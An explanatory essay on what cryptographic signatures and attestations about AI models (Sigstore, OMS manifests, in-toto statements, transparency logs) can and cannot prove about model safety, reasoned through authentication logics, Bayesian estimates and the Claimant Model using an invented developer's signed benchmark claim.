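# Cryptographic attestation of AI governance claims: what a signature proves and what it cannot prove about model safety

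## Signatures, attestations and admission gates

Cryptographic attestation means digitally signing a statement about an identified object so that others can later check which key signed the statement and whether anyone has altered it since. Software publishers have signed programs this way for decades. AI developers, auditors and automated pipelines now also sign statements about models, such as which files make up a model, what data and code went into it, how it scored on a safety test and which rules it meets. A regulator, customer or piece of software may act on such a statement. How far the signature justifies this depends on the systems used to produce and check it, which few of them examine.

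The discussion below uses one invented example throughout. A developer, D, trains a language model, M, and tests it on a benchmark, B, which contains 3,000 harmful requests. D then signs this sentence: "model M complied with 0 of 3,000 harmful requests in benchmark B, so it is safe to deploy". D is the claimant, the party that signs a claim. A company deciding whether to install M is the relying party, the one that acts on the claim. The signed sentence is a self-attestation because D made the model it describes.

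The signature covers both of the claims that the sentence joins with "so". The first, that M complied with none of the 3,000 requests, is the result of one test run on a particular set of files, and it is true or false whatever anyone thinks of the benchmark. The second, that M is safe to deploy, is an inference that needs premises D has not written down: that the requests in B resemble the ones M will receive, that the grader could recognise compliance, that M behaves in use as it did under test, and that answering harmful requests is the main way M could do damage. D could report the result honestly and still be wrong about safety.

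### Digests, keys and signatures

Signing begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a digest. The most common hash function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing even one bit of the file in practice gives a different one. Some files must share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. A digest can therefore stand in for a file. It identifies M's weights (the numbers that training produced) without describing them, and nobody can learn from it how M behaves.

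Hashing a typical 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor, according to Spoczynski and Melara (2025) in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They also point out that the files must still be moved to the graphics processors that run the model after the check, and an attacker could alter them on the way without the check detecting it.

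A signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation uses random numbers to produce a private key *sk*, which the signer keeps, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. It must be infeasible to work out *sk* from *pk*. Signing takes the private key and a message *m* and returns a signature, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns accept or reject. An honestly made signature always passes: Verify(*pk*, *m*, Sign(*sk*, *m*)) = accept. If someone changes "0 of 3,000" to "9 of 3,000" after D has signed, verification fails.

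In the elliptic-curve scheme common in model signing, the verifier checks whether an equation holds for the message's digest, the signature and the public key. Popular accounts often describe verification as decrypting the signature with the public key, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) does so for conventional keys. That description loosely fits RSA, an older scheme, but the elliptic-curve scheme involves no decryption.

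A signature is useful only if nobody can produce a valid σ without *sk*. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gives the standard definition of this goal as a game. The adversary receives the public key and may choose messages for the owner of the private key to sign, picking each one after seeing the previous signatures. To win, the adversary must produce a valid signature on a message the owner never signed. A scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. The paper also presents a scheme that meets this standard, based on the difficulty of factoring large integers.

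The definition deliberately favors the attacker. It lets the attacker choose messages for the owner to sign, because real signers do sign other people's messages (a build server signs whatever the pipeline sends it), and it counts a forgery as a break even if the forged message is gibberish. It places no requirement on what messages mean, so an owner who signs a false sentence still produces a valid signature.

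### Tying a key to a name

A successful verification shows that someone who could use the private key matching *pk* signed the message. To conclude that D signed it, the relying party also needs a reason to think that *pk* belongs to D. D might hand over *pk* in person, but more often the reason is a certificate, which is a statement that the key belongs to a particular name, signed by a certificate authority that the relying party already trusts. The authority's own key may depend on another certificate, and the chain ends in a root key that the relying party has accepted in advance. A signer can also issue its own certificate, though Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

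Conventional signing keys stay in use for months or years, and a thief who copies one can sign as its owner for as long as relying parties accept it. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, shortens that exposure. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure for models. The training workflow, or the developer, logs in with an existing account through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind "sign in with Google" buttons. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that binds a new public key to that account and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that signers can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. The log entry includes a timestamp, so a relying party can confirm years later that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. People call this "keyless" signing,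 although the signer does use a key and just doesn't need to keep it afterward.

According to *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of Sigstore's tool for signing models, a person can sign with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and an automated job can sign under an identity such as a particular workflow file in a GitHub repository. D's certificate might therefore contain an employee's email address or a file path. Someone has to know that this address or path represents D, and the relying party has to supply both the expected identity and the expected login provider when checking the signature. If D monitors the log for its own identity, as the documentation advises signers to do, it can discover a signature made with a hijacked account, but the log can't prevent one.

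### Inside an attestation

A signature needs a message, and if software is to read the message it needs a fixed shape. Much of the work on models uses in-toto, an open format for attestations about software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. One identifies the version of the format. The *subject* lists the objects that the attestation is about, each with a digest and, optionally, a name. The *predicate type* identifies what kind of claim follows, and the *predicate* holds the claim. D's sentence about M could look like this, with invented values and the digest cut short:

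```
{
  "_type": "(identifier of in-toto Statement v1)",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "model-M",
      "digest": { "sha256": "7c1e...a904" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:benchmark-result:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "benchmark": "B",
    "requests": 3000,
    "complied": 0,
    "conclusion": "safe to deploy"
  }
}
```

Software matches subjects by digest alone, so the model's name does not matter. If D retrains the model and keeps the name, the digest changes and the old attestation no longer applies. The predicate has no comparable check. Whoever defines the predicate type decides what it contains, and "complied" and "conclusion" are fields like any others.

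A model is seldom one file, so something has to connect the single digest in the subject to the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces the model can process). OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, does this job. It is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its core as a manifest: a list of all the files with a hash for each, under one signature that covers the entire list. For M it would contain roughly this:

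```
subject:         model-M    sha256 7c1e...a904
                 (root digest, computed from the list below)
predicate type:  model signature, version 1.0
predicate:
    config.json       sha256 19f0...33bd
    tokenizer.json    sha256 e2a7...0c51
    weights-1.bin     sha256 5b88...f716
    weights-2.bin     sha256 c43d...9e02
```

The signature is stored in a separate file beside the model, so signing does not change the model. It covers a manifest, which lists the digests of the model's files. According to Red Hat, signing each file separately would let a user combine validly signed files from different versions into a model that nobody released. To verify a model, the tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares the two sets of digests. In a demonstration, Red Hat signs a small IBM model, verifies it, deletes its configuration file and runs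 the check again, which fails with a signature mismatch.

The manifest protects only the files it lists. Sigstore's programmer's guide, *model_signing*, includes an example in which the signer leaves out README.md. On Hugging Face, that file is the model card, where a developer describes a model's tests and limits. A signer who copied the example there would leave the model card unsigned, while the weights would still verify.

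NVIDIA is the largest adopter so far. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major model hub to offer this. To verify a model, a user downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the open-source tool. One of NVIDIA's illustrations shows the "signed" badge on the page of a Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature can reveal later changes to the files but not earlier tampering.

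An OMS manifest carries no benchmark scores. Maruseac and colleagues wanted to extend the format to hold richer metadata, including training data sources and "compliance attributes". ralphbean's proposal on the project's issue tracker, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, argues instead that the model signature should cover only the files, and that every other claim should be a separate attestation with its own signature. Auditors and scanners can then add findings for years without invalidating the original signature. However, someone who passes the model on can drop an attestation and leave the model's signature intact. ralphbean's remedy is for relying parties to require the attestations they care about, but this only helps with attestations they know to expect, so a critical audit they have never heard of could still be removed without their noticing.

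### Three kinds of claim

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives the fullest account of what people might want to sign about a model. It is guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It recommends signed claims based on what it calls the claimant model, in which relying parties decide which signers to trust and stop trusting any signer caught making a false claim. It distinguishes three kinds of claim, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A".

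An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, for example "model M has the digest 7c1e...a904, as attested by D". Anyone who has the files can recompute the digest, and relies on D only to confirm that these are the files D meant to release.

A provenance claim states how a model was made, for example "D produced M by fine-tuning the base model with digest 88d2...41c7 on the dataset with digest 40ab...d9e3, as attested by D". Formats for such claims already exist. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, has a predicate with fields for the build type, its parameters, the digests of all inputs, the identity of the build system, and the start and finish times. Nobody can tell from the finished files whether these details are correct. A sceptic can sometimes repeat an ordinary software build and compare digests, but Spoczynski and Melara note that randomness and hardware dependence complicate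 this kind of check for model training.

A property claim describes how a model behaves or performs. The Coalition for Secure AI's template for these claims is very open: "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". Its example is a benchmark score. Ordinary software supply chains mostly rely on integrity and provenance claims, but the Coalition added property claims because machine-learning systems are hard to understand from their parts. D's test result is a property claim, and so is D's inference that the model "is safe to deploy", because the scheme does not distinguish measurements from judgements. The same guidance cautions that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and that producers must also test and document their models.

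Proposed formats already mix measured values with values the issuer merely asserts. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that lapsed in October 2026 without becoming a standard. It includes a sample record for a training corpus of 15 million documents. One field holds a single digest computed from the digests of all the documents, and another reads "all_licensed": true. One signature covers both fields, although anyone with the corpus could recompute the digest, while the licensing claim rests on the issuer's word.

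An admission gate is software that checks a model's files and attestations against a policy before letting the model into an environment, such as a company's production servers. A gate can process D's attestation without anyone reading it. It compares signatures, digests and fields with what its policy requires, then admits or refuses M.

### What verification takes for granted

When the tool prints "verification succeeded" for D's attestation, the relying party still has to assume that the key belongs to the named signer, that the private key has stayed private and that the algorithms are sound.

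The link between a key and a name is only as reliable as whoever vouches for it. A certificate authority can make a mistake or be fooled by an impostor. Sigstore shifts much of this burden to the login provider, so an attacker who takes over a signer's Google or GitHub account can obtain a genuine certificate in the signer's name. Private keys can also be stolen, and verification cannot distinguish a signature made with a stolen key from one made by the key's owner. Signers can reduce this risk by keeping long-lived keys in dedicated hardware that never releases them, and Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave a thief little time to use a stolen key. Neither measure stops an insider who has permission to sign.

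The hash function must be sound as well as the signature scheme. If an attacker could prepare two models with the same digest, a signature on the harmless one would also be valid for the other. An in-toto subject may list several digests from different hash functions, and it counts as matching if any one of them matches. Listing a stronger digest alongside a SHA-1 digest therefore does not protect a relying party that still accepts SHA-1, for which researchers have been able to construct collisions since 2017. The specification leaves the signer and relying party to agree on which functions are acceptable.

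Signature schemes can also fail, sometimes before deployment. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which affected no production system. A cryptographer's commentary, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that outsiders could easily check a result of this sort because the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice, which is more than the 1988 definition requires for a break.

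On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are as old as the methods themselves, and nobody had announced them before. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. Readers cannot tell from the statement whether any signature schemes are affected.

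Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wants them to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another. Attestations need that ability as much as networks do, because a model can stay in service for years after its developer signs for it. If the algorithm weakens in the meantime, the developer must be able to re-sign the record about the model with a better one, and every relying party must be able to stop accepting the old signature.

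## What follows from a valid signature, step by step

Suppose the cryptography is sound and D's attestation verifies. The relying party wants to infer "M complied with 0 of 3,000 harmful requests", and from that "M is safe to deploy". Computer scientists worked out most of the logic of this inference in the late 1980s while checking login and key-exchange protocols. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had found redundancies or security flaws in many published protocols. Their *A Logic of Authentication* (a research report in 1989, a journal article in 1990) gives a small set of rules for deriving what each party to a protocol may believe after a message arrives. The method begins by writing down every assumption.

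### Three rules and an example

The logic deals with principals, which may be people, computers or services, and with the statements they send each other. Call the relying party R, and let X stand for D's signed sentence. Burrows and colleagues define these expressions:

- "R believes X" means that R is entitled to act as though X is true.
- "R sees X" means that someone has sent R a message containing X, and R can read it.
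- "D said X" means that D at some time sent a message containing X, and believed X when sending it.
- "D controls X" means that D is an authority on X, whom others should trust on that matter.
- "fresh(X)" means that nobody sent X in any message before the current run of the protocol.

Three rules lead from a signature to a belief. In each one, the premises above the line entitle R to the conclusion below it.

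```
Message meaning
    R believes (pk is D's public key)     R sees X signed with sk
    -------------------------------------------------------------
    R believes (D said X)

Nonce verification
    R believes fresh(X)     R believes (D said X)
    -------------------------------------------------------------
    R believes (D believes X)

Jurisdiction
    R believes (D controls X)     R believes (D believes X)
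    -------------------------------------------------------------
    R believes X
```

The message-meaning rule is the only one that involves a signature. R runs the verification tool, which confirms that the signature matches *pk*, and relies on a certificate to believe that *pk* is D's. In this logic, if *pk* is D's key, then nobody except D, or someone D trusts, will ever discover *sk*. If R accepts all of this, R may believe that D said X.

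But someone first has to decide what X is. The bytes D signed are a record containing the field "complied": 0. Burrows and colleagues translate messages into statements by hand, using the guideline that a message means X if any recipient may deduce that the sender must have believed X when sending it. D's field could mean that an automated grader flagged no answers, or that a person read all 3,000 answers and found nothing harmful. It also doesn't show whether D tried each request once or a hundred times. If D's build server signs whatever the pipeline sends it, the guideline fails, because the server can sign a record without anyone believing what it states. R can then conclude only that the pipeline produced this record.

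### Where honesty comes in

The nonce-verification rule exists mainly to stop attackers from replaying old messages. A nonce is a value created for one occasion, such as a random number or a timestamp, and its presence shows that the message is new. But the rule also lets R infer "D believes X" from "D said X", which requires D to be sincere. Burrows and colleagues defined "said" so that anyone who said X must have believed it at the time. They could assume this because they were studying only trustworthy parties under attack from outsiders. R can't assume that D is sincere, because D has a commercial interest in the model.

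Abadi and Tuttle (1991), in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, argued that honesty was not a reasonable assumption even for protocols. Some perfectly good protocols require a party to forward messages that it may not believe. They also argued that honesty has no clear definition in this setting, since the same protocol can be honest in one environment and not in another. In their version, "D said X" means only that D sent X. If X is fresh, it follows that D "says" X, meaning that D sent it recently. Their jurisdiction axiom then goes directly to the truth of the statement:

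```
(D controls X) and (D says X)  implies  X
```

This removes belief from the chain, but R still has to consider whether D is honest. "D controls X" must now guarantee that X is true whenever D says it, so D has to be both honest and right. The original rules are more useful to R because they keep those two requirements separate, and a dishonest developer calls for a different remedy than a mistaken one.

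### Old statements and limited authority

D's attestation also doesn't fit the freshness premise well. Login protocols run in seconds, and each run can include a new nonce. D signs once and publishes the attestation beside the model, where thousands of relying parties may read the same bytes over several years. Under the strict definition, X is fresh for at most the first of them. R can learn from a log timestamp when D signed, but R needs to know whether D still stands by the statement. For example, D may have discovered since signing that its grader missed answers in Portuguese.

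Of the two claims in D's sentence, only "safe to deploy" can become false later. This can happen without any change to M, for example if someone publishes a new way to get around refusals. The count of 0 in 3,000 describes a past test, so later events can't change whether it is true.

The 1989 logic uses "controls" to express authority. Its standard example is a server that generates encryption keys. The other parties trust the server on whether a key is good, and it is well placed to know because it made the key. D is similarly well placed to know the test result, because D ran the test and has the logs. D is much less well placed to know whether M is "safe to deploy", which depends on who will use M at R's company, with what tools and for what purpose. R can therefore accept D's authority on the test result while rejecting it on safety.

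The table lists everything R needs in order to reach X.

| Premise | What R may then conclude | What supports the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a signature without *sk* | Someone used *sk* on these bytes | Years of failed attempts to break the scheme |
| *pk* is D's, and only D can use *sk* | D signed these bytes | A certificate, and D's care with its key |
| R's files have the digest that D signed | The bytes refer to R's copy of M | R hashes the files |
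| The bytes express X | D said X | A published definition of each field |
| D is sincere | D believed X when signing | D's record and incentives |
| D has not changed its mind | D believes X now | A recent date, and no later correction |
| D is an authority on X | X is true | Evidence that D's test measures what X describes |

Verification software checks for forgery, who owns the key, and whether the files match the digest. R has to find support for the other premises elsewhere. Even then, R's conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest of them.

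### "Says" and "speaks for"

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, developed a different logic, whose authors included Burrows as well as Abadi. They wanted to explain how a computer decides whether to grant a request that arrives through several other machines. Their theory leaves out belief, secrecy and freshness. Its main operators are "A says s" and "A speaks for B", which means that whenever A says something, others may treat B as having said it too. A key counts as a principal and can therefore say things. For D's attestation the derivation goes like this, with C standing for the certificate authority's key:

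```
1.  C says (pk speaks for D)      the certificate
2.  C speaks for D                R's trust in the authority
3.  pk speaks for D               from 1 and 2
4.  pk says X                     the signature verifies
5.  D says X                      from 3 and 4
```

The derivation stops at "D says X". The theory has only one axiom for moving from "A says s" to s, called handoff, and it applies only when s has the form "B speaks for A". If D says that a key speaks for D, then it does, because D is entitled to choose its own representatives. The theory has no comparable rule for statements about M.

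The "so" in D's sentence doesn't establish that M is safe either. An axiom of the theory allows reasoning inside "says". If D says that M complied with 0 of 3,000 requests, and D says that this implies M is safe, then D says that M is safe. R has learned what D is committed to, but still has only D's word for the premises and the conclusion.

Line 2 is a strong premise, because if C speaks for D without restriction, any statement the certificate authority makes counts as D's. Lampson and colleagues mention a weaker form of "speaks for" that holds only for certain statements, such as those about one file. D could similarly let its testing team's key speak for the company only on benchmark results. A signature from that key under "safe to deploy" would then not count as D's statement.

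The 1992 theory also allows for the possibility that a party quoting another is mistaken or lying. If D signs "laboratory L found 0 of 3,000", R may conclude that D says that L says so, but R needs L's own signature to conclude that L said it.

All this was enough for access control, which Lampson and colleagues designed the theory for. When a user asks to read a file, the computer has to identify the user and check whether they are on the list. If the file's owner has authorised the request, there is no further fact for the owner to be wrong about. Lampson and colleagues give the request "read file foo" a truth value by reading it as "it would be a good thing to read file foo". An admission gate has much the same structure, with "admit M" as the request, but D does not decide whether M is safe.

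### The limit in current standards

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June as RFC 9943, sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's design for services that log signed statements. Section 9.2 states that "Issuers can make false Statements either intentionally or unintentionally" and that registering a statement proves only that an issuer produced it.

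Before registering a statement, a logging service must verify the signature, check the issuer against its list of accepted authorities and apply its own registration policy. It may inspect the contents but doesn't have to, and the issuer may even encrypt them. The receipt therefore shows that the service recorded D's statement, which helps others hold D to it later.

Birkholz and colleagues also note that a signature may still verify after people have found the signed information unreliable, if revoking that one item is too hard. An issuer that learns of a change in an artifact's quality should register a new statement about the same subject. R would have to look for the new statement, and D might not have registered one, because issuers can choose which statements to submit.

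W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), the web standards body's draft format for digital credentials, likewise explains that "verifiable" does not imply that a credential's claims are true. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, makes the same point about records of what AI systems do while running. AIREP is an experimental protocol that separates a decision, such as blocking an action, from the delivery of that instruction, its execution and its effect. Abak lists what each layer of evidence can establish, from a well-formed record to agreement among several records, and marks real-world truth as not established. The holder of a valid key can sign a false report or leave out events.

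Some proposals for signed governance records do not keep to these steps. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for shared technical protocols in AI governance, proposes signed manifests of a model's risks, including evaluation results. It argues that regulators would need to trust only "the integrity of the verification chain" rather than the developer's claims directly. If the developer signs, a sound chain establishes only that D said X, and the regulator must still establish D's sincerity and authority. If an accredited third party signs instead, the regulator must establish the same things about the third party. *Position* acknowledges that bad data can still enter the manifest, but expects signing to make deception more costly and false claims provable. That is a reasonable argument for signing, but it concerns what happens after someone has discovered the falsehood.

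### A signed claim as testimony

Philosophers call learning from what others tell us testimony, and a signed claim is testimony from an identified speaker. That is not a reason to dismiss it. People rely on the word of others even for the shape of the earth and their own birthdays, and science relies on it too (Lipton 1998, *The Epistemology of Testimony*). David Hume held that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*).

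Speakers can fail a listener through insincerity or incompetence, roughly the two faults that the 1989 rules separate as "believes" and "controls". Philosophers disagree about what a listener needs to set these worries aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes the main dispute as whether testimony is an independent source of authority. Reductionists think it is not, so trust must rest on other sources such as perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists think a speaker's word can itself be a reason for trust, and they commonly add that the listener must have no reason for doubt.

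R doesn't have to settle this. D has a commercial interest in the answer, which is a reason for doubt on any view, so R should look for evidence about D and its testing. If an automated pipeline did the signing, the question is whether the people who built it and decided what it would sign were sincere.

### How much a signature should move a belief

R can put rough numbers on this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Take D's claim about the test result, and suppose that R thought it 70% likely before seeing any signature. Let *a* be the chance that D would sign the claim if it were true, and *b* the chance that D would sign it if it were false. After seeing D's signature, and for now ignoring forgery, R should believe the claim with probability

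```
        0.70 × a
-----------------------
 0.70 × a  +  0.30 × b
```

A developer with a good result will nearly always publish it, so *a* is set at 0.95. If D would sign a false claim half the time, *b* is 0.50, and the probability is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.150), or about 0.82. The table gives the probability for other values of *b*, and the probability R should assign if D had the chance to sign and did not.

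| Chance that D signs if the claim is false | Probability of the claim if D signs | Probability of the claim if D does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When *b* is 0.95, D is as likely to sign if the claim is false as if it is true, so R learns nothing about the claim's truth from the signature, even though the signature is valid. How much R learns depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 19 when *b* is 0.05, 1.9 when it is 0.50 and 1 when it is 0.95.

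The last column shows why a careful signer's silence can be informative. R can draw that inference only when R knows that D could have signed and had no other reason to hold back. Usually R sees only the attestations D chose to publish and does not know how many tests D ran without publishing the results.

To include forgery, let *f* be the chance that someone else produces a valid signature on the claim when D has not signed it. The chance of seeing a valid signature becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* if the claim is true and *b* + (1 − *b*)*f* if it is false. Using the same *f* in both cases is generous to the signature as evidence, since forgers have more reason to sign a false claim.

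With *b* at 0.05, a very weak scheme with *f* at 0.20 would lower R's probability from 0.98 to 0.90. If anyone could forge at will, *f* would be 1 and R's probability would return to 0.70. A good signature scheme prevents that loss, but once *f* is as small as one in 2^128, reducing it further changes R's probability by less than one part in 10^38. A stronger scheme does not change *a* or *b*, which depend on how D behaves and how well D tests. If *b* is 0.50, better cryptography cannot raise R's probability above 0.82.

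R shouldn't treat a negligible *f* as permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI note in their December statement that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them. If a scheme fails, *f* rises and R's probability falls back toward 0.70. Replacing the scheme restores the earlier probability but does not raise it further.

The same signature can be good evidence for one of D's claims and poor evidence for the other. Suppose D is scrupulous about test results, so that *b* is 0.05 for the count of 0 in 3,000. For "M is safe to deploy", R again starts at 0.70. If M is unsafe, the reason may well be something that benchmark B doesn't test, such as helping a user break into computers over a long series of innocent-looking steps. D wouldn't know about the problem, would see the same clean result, and would sign in good faith. If that would happen 80% of the time when M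 is unsafe, *b* for the safety claim is 0.80, and D's signature raises R's probability only from 0.70 to about 0.73, even though D is honest.

These figures are invented, and R would have to estimate the real ones from D's record, incentives and methods. But they show that a proposal for better attestation must make D less likely to sign when the claim is false, perhaps by penalizing false claims, having the test system record the result itself, or asking somebody else to sign.

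### Four ways a valid signature can mislead

A signed lie is a signed claim that the claimant knows to be false. For example, D sees that M complied with nine requests, but writes 0 and signs. The key is D's and the bytes are intact, but D does not believe the claim. D could also lie without inventing a number, by dropping the nine requests that M failed and describing the result as coming from the whole of benchmark B.

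An honest error is a false claim that the claimant believes. For example, D's grader might count any answer that opens with a phrase such as "I can't help with that" as a refusal, even if instructions for making a weapon follow. D believes the total and signs. D is sincere, but the premise that D is an authority on the result fails. Better incentives may encourage D to check its grader more carefully, but they won't reveal a fault that D's checks can't detect.

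A captured signer is one whose key or signing process somebody else controls. If a thief has signed with *sk*, R is wrong to believe that D said X. An attacker can also change what gets signed without touching the key. Birkholz and colleagues list compromised test tools and falsified test results among the threats to a software supply chain. If an attacker alters M's score before the pipeline signs it, the pipeline signs D's altered record with D's key, even though nobody at D has lied. Birkholz and colleagues urge issuers to announce a compromised key clearly, so that others can reject what it signed, but leave the method of revocation to others. R may not hear of the compromise until long after installing M.

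Lies, errors and captured signers all raise the chance that R will see a valid signature on a false claim. R can also go wrong when the signed claim is true, by inferring too much from it. Suppose M complied with none of the 3,000 requests, and D signed only that result, without adding "so it is safe to deploy". R might conclude that M will refuse harmful requests in every language, or after R has fine-tuned it. The premises about D's honesty and competence still hold, but R's conclusion is broader than X, and nobody signed it.

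A claimant can encourage this kind of mistake by leaving something out. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes an experiment with C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of how an image or video was made. The researchers used the same certificate and key to sign two records for AI-generated images. One identified the image as AI-generated. The other listed an edit in a photo program and omitted the image's source field, which the standard permits. Both records were cryptographically valid, and a viewer who saw the second could easily think a person had made the image.

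Abak's protocol is meant to limit such inferences by requiring every record to list what it covers and what it does not. For D's attestation, the exclusions might include other languages, fine-tuned versions of M and conversations longer than one message. The signature protects the list from later changes, but D writes the list and can leave out a gap it would rather not mention or has never noticed.

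## The case for signed claims: the signer can be held to them

People who favor signed claims mostly accept that a signed claim can be false, but argue that D can't credibly deny having made it. If D publishes its test result on a web page, it can edit the page after an incident and dispute what the old version said. A copy saved by R proves little to a court or a journalist, since R could have altered it. A signed attestation is much harder to dispute, because R could not have forged D's signature. D also can't say later that it meant an earlier version of M, because it signed M's digest along with the result. D's remaining excuse is that somebody stole the key, which becomes harder to believe the longer the attestation stays public without D objecting.

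### The Claimant Model

Google engineers built a design method around this kind of accountability. The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software Trillian, assigns four roles. A claimant makes a claim. A believer acts on it in a way that it would not if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true and reports false claims to an arbiter, who can do something about them. In the documentation's main example, a certificate authority claims that it has permission to certify a key for a website, and a browser believes it. Only the website's owner knows whether it gave permission, so the owner is the verifier. The browser's vendor is the arbiter because it can stop trusting the authority.

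Under the claimant model, the claimant must sign a statement, and a reader must be able to work out the claim from that statement alone. The claim must also be falsifiable, and if it has several parts, each part needs a verifier. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* explains that verifiers are so important because any claimant might eventually issue a false claim, through a bug, greed, coercion or a stolen key, and the believer usually has no way to check.

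In the running example, D is the claimant, R is the believer, and the action is installing M. The other two roles vary with each part of what D signed.

| Part of the claim | Who can verify it | Who can act if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| These files are M as D released it | D, from its release records | D, by warning users and replacing its key |
| M complied with 0 of 3,000 requests in B | Anyone with M, B, the grader and D's test settings | R, model hubs, regulators, courts |
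| M is safe to deploy | Nobody before deployment; afterwards, whoever investigates incidents | The same parties, once they agree on what "safe" meant |

The verifier of "safe to deploy" is the hardest role to fill. In a similar case, Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* describes an invented phone maker that signs each software update and so claims, among other things, that the update is "functionally correct and without known attack vectors". The guide names an outside security company as verifier. Google TrustFabric's *Clarify your verifiable system design* uses the same example and acknowledges that this check is slow manual work and that the security company does not inspect every version. The phone maker's claim is still easier to refute than D's, because one attack that was already public would refute it, whereas if someone misuses M, D can reply that "safe"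 never meant harmless no matter who uses it.

Arbiters are also a problem, because no single party can cut D off from its customers the way a browser vendor can cut off a certificate authority. For the phone maker, the guide lists the press, regulators and citizens who sue as arbiters. Sigsum, a logging project that describes its own system with the Claimant Model, says there is "no official body" for some of its claims and that a false claim would affect only reputation.

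A believer can act on a claim before or after it is verified. Under "trust but verify", R installs M on the basis of D's claim and relies on a verifier to detect later if the claim is false. Under "verify before use", R waits for the claim to be checked before installing M. The Trillian documentation suggests the first strategy for low-stakes actions and claimants with a good reputation, and more verification as the potential loss grows. It also warns that verification seldom settles a claim permanently, so R has to decide how much confidence it needs before acting.

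### One list for everyone

"Trust but verify" works only if verifiers can find the claims that believers rely on. Suppose D signs "0 of 3,000" for its customers and "9 of 3,000" for a regulator. Both signatures are valid, and neither audience has reason to suspect that the other statement exists. If R accepts only attestations that appear in a public transparency log, D has to publish what it tells R where the regulator can also read it. The logs chapter of Trillian's *Claimant Model* calls this property discoverability and treats it as the main purpose of a log.

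The log operator hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats this until a single root digest remains. The operator then signs a checkpoint, which contains the root and the number of entries. To prove that D's attestation is in the log, the operator gives R the few neighboring digests R needs to recompute the root. This takes three digests for a log of eight entries and about 20 for a log of a million. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) describes this structure and a second short proof, which shows that today's log still contains everything a client saw in an earlier one. An operator who removed or changed D's old statement could not produce the second proof.

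A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to customers and the other to the regulator. Each log would pass every check when examined alone. People can discover this split view only by comparing checkpoints, so logs need witnesses, outside parties that collect and share checkpoints. When Google announced the first stable version of the model-signing library in April 2025, it wrote that Sigstore's public log ensures split-view attacks "are not possible". The Trillian documentation makes a more qualified claim, that an entry is tamper-evident only if people can get a checkpoint covering it from a source the log operator doesn't control.

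RFC 9943, the design by Birkholz and colleagues, extends logging from web certificates to any signed statement about a product. The logging service returns a receipt that D can attach to the attestation and R can verify offline. The service must register its own admission rules in the log and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks it made on each statement. Statements carry an identifier for their subject, so R can collect everything that D, an auditor or a critic has registered about M, including statements that contradict each other.

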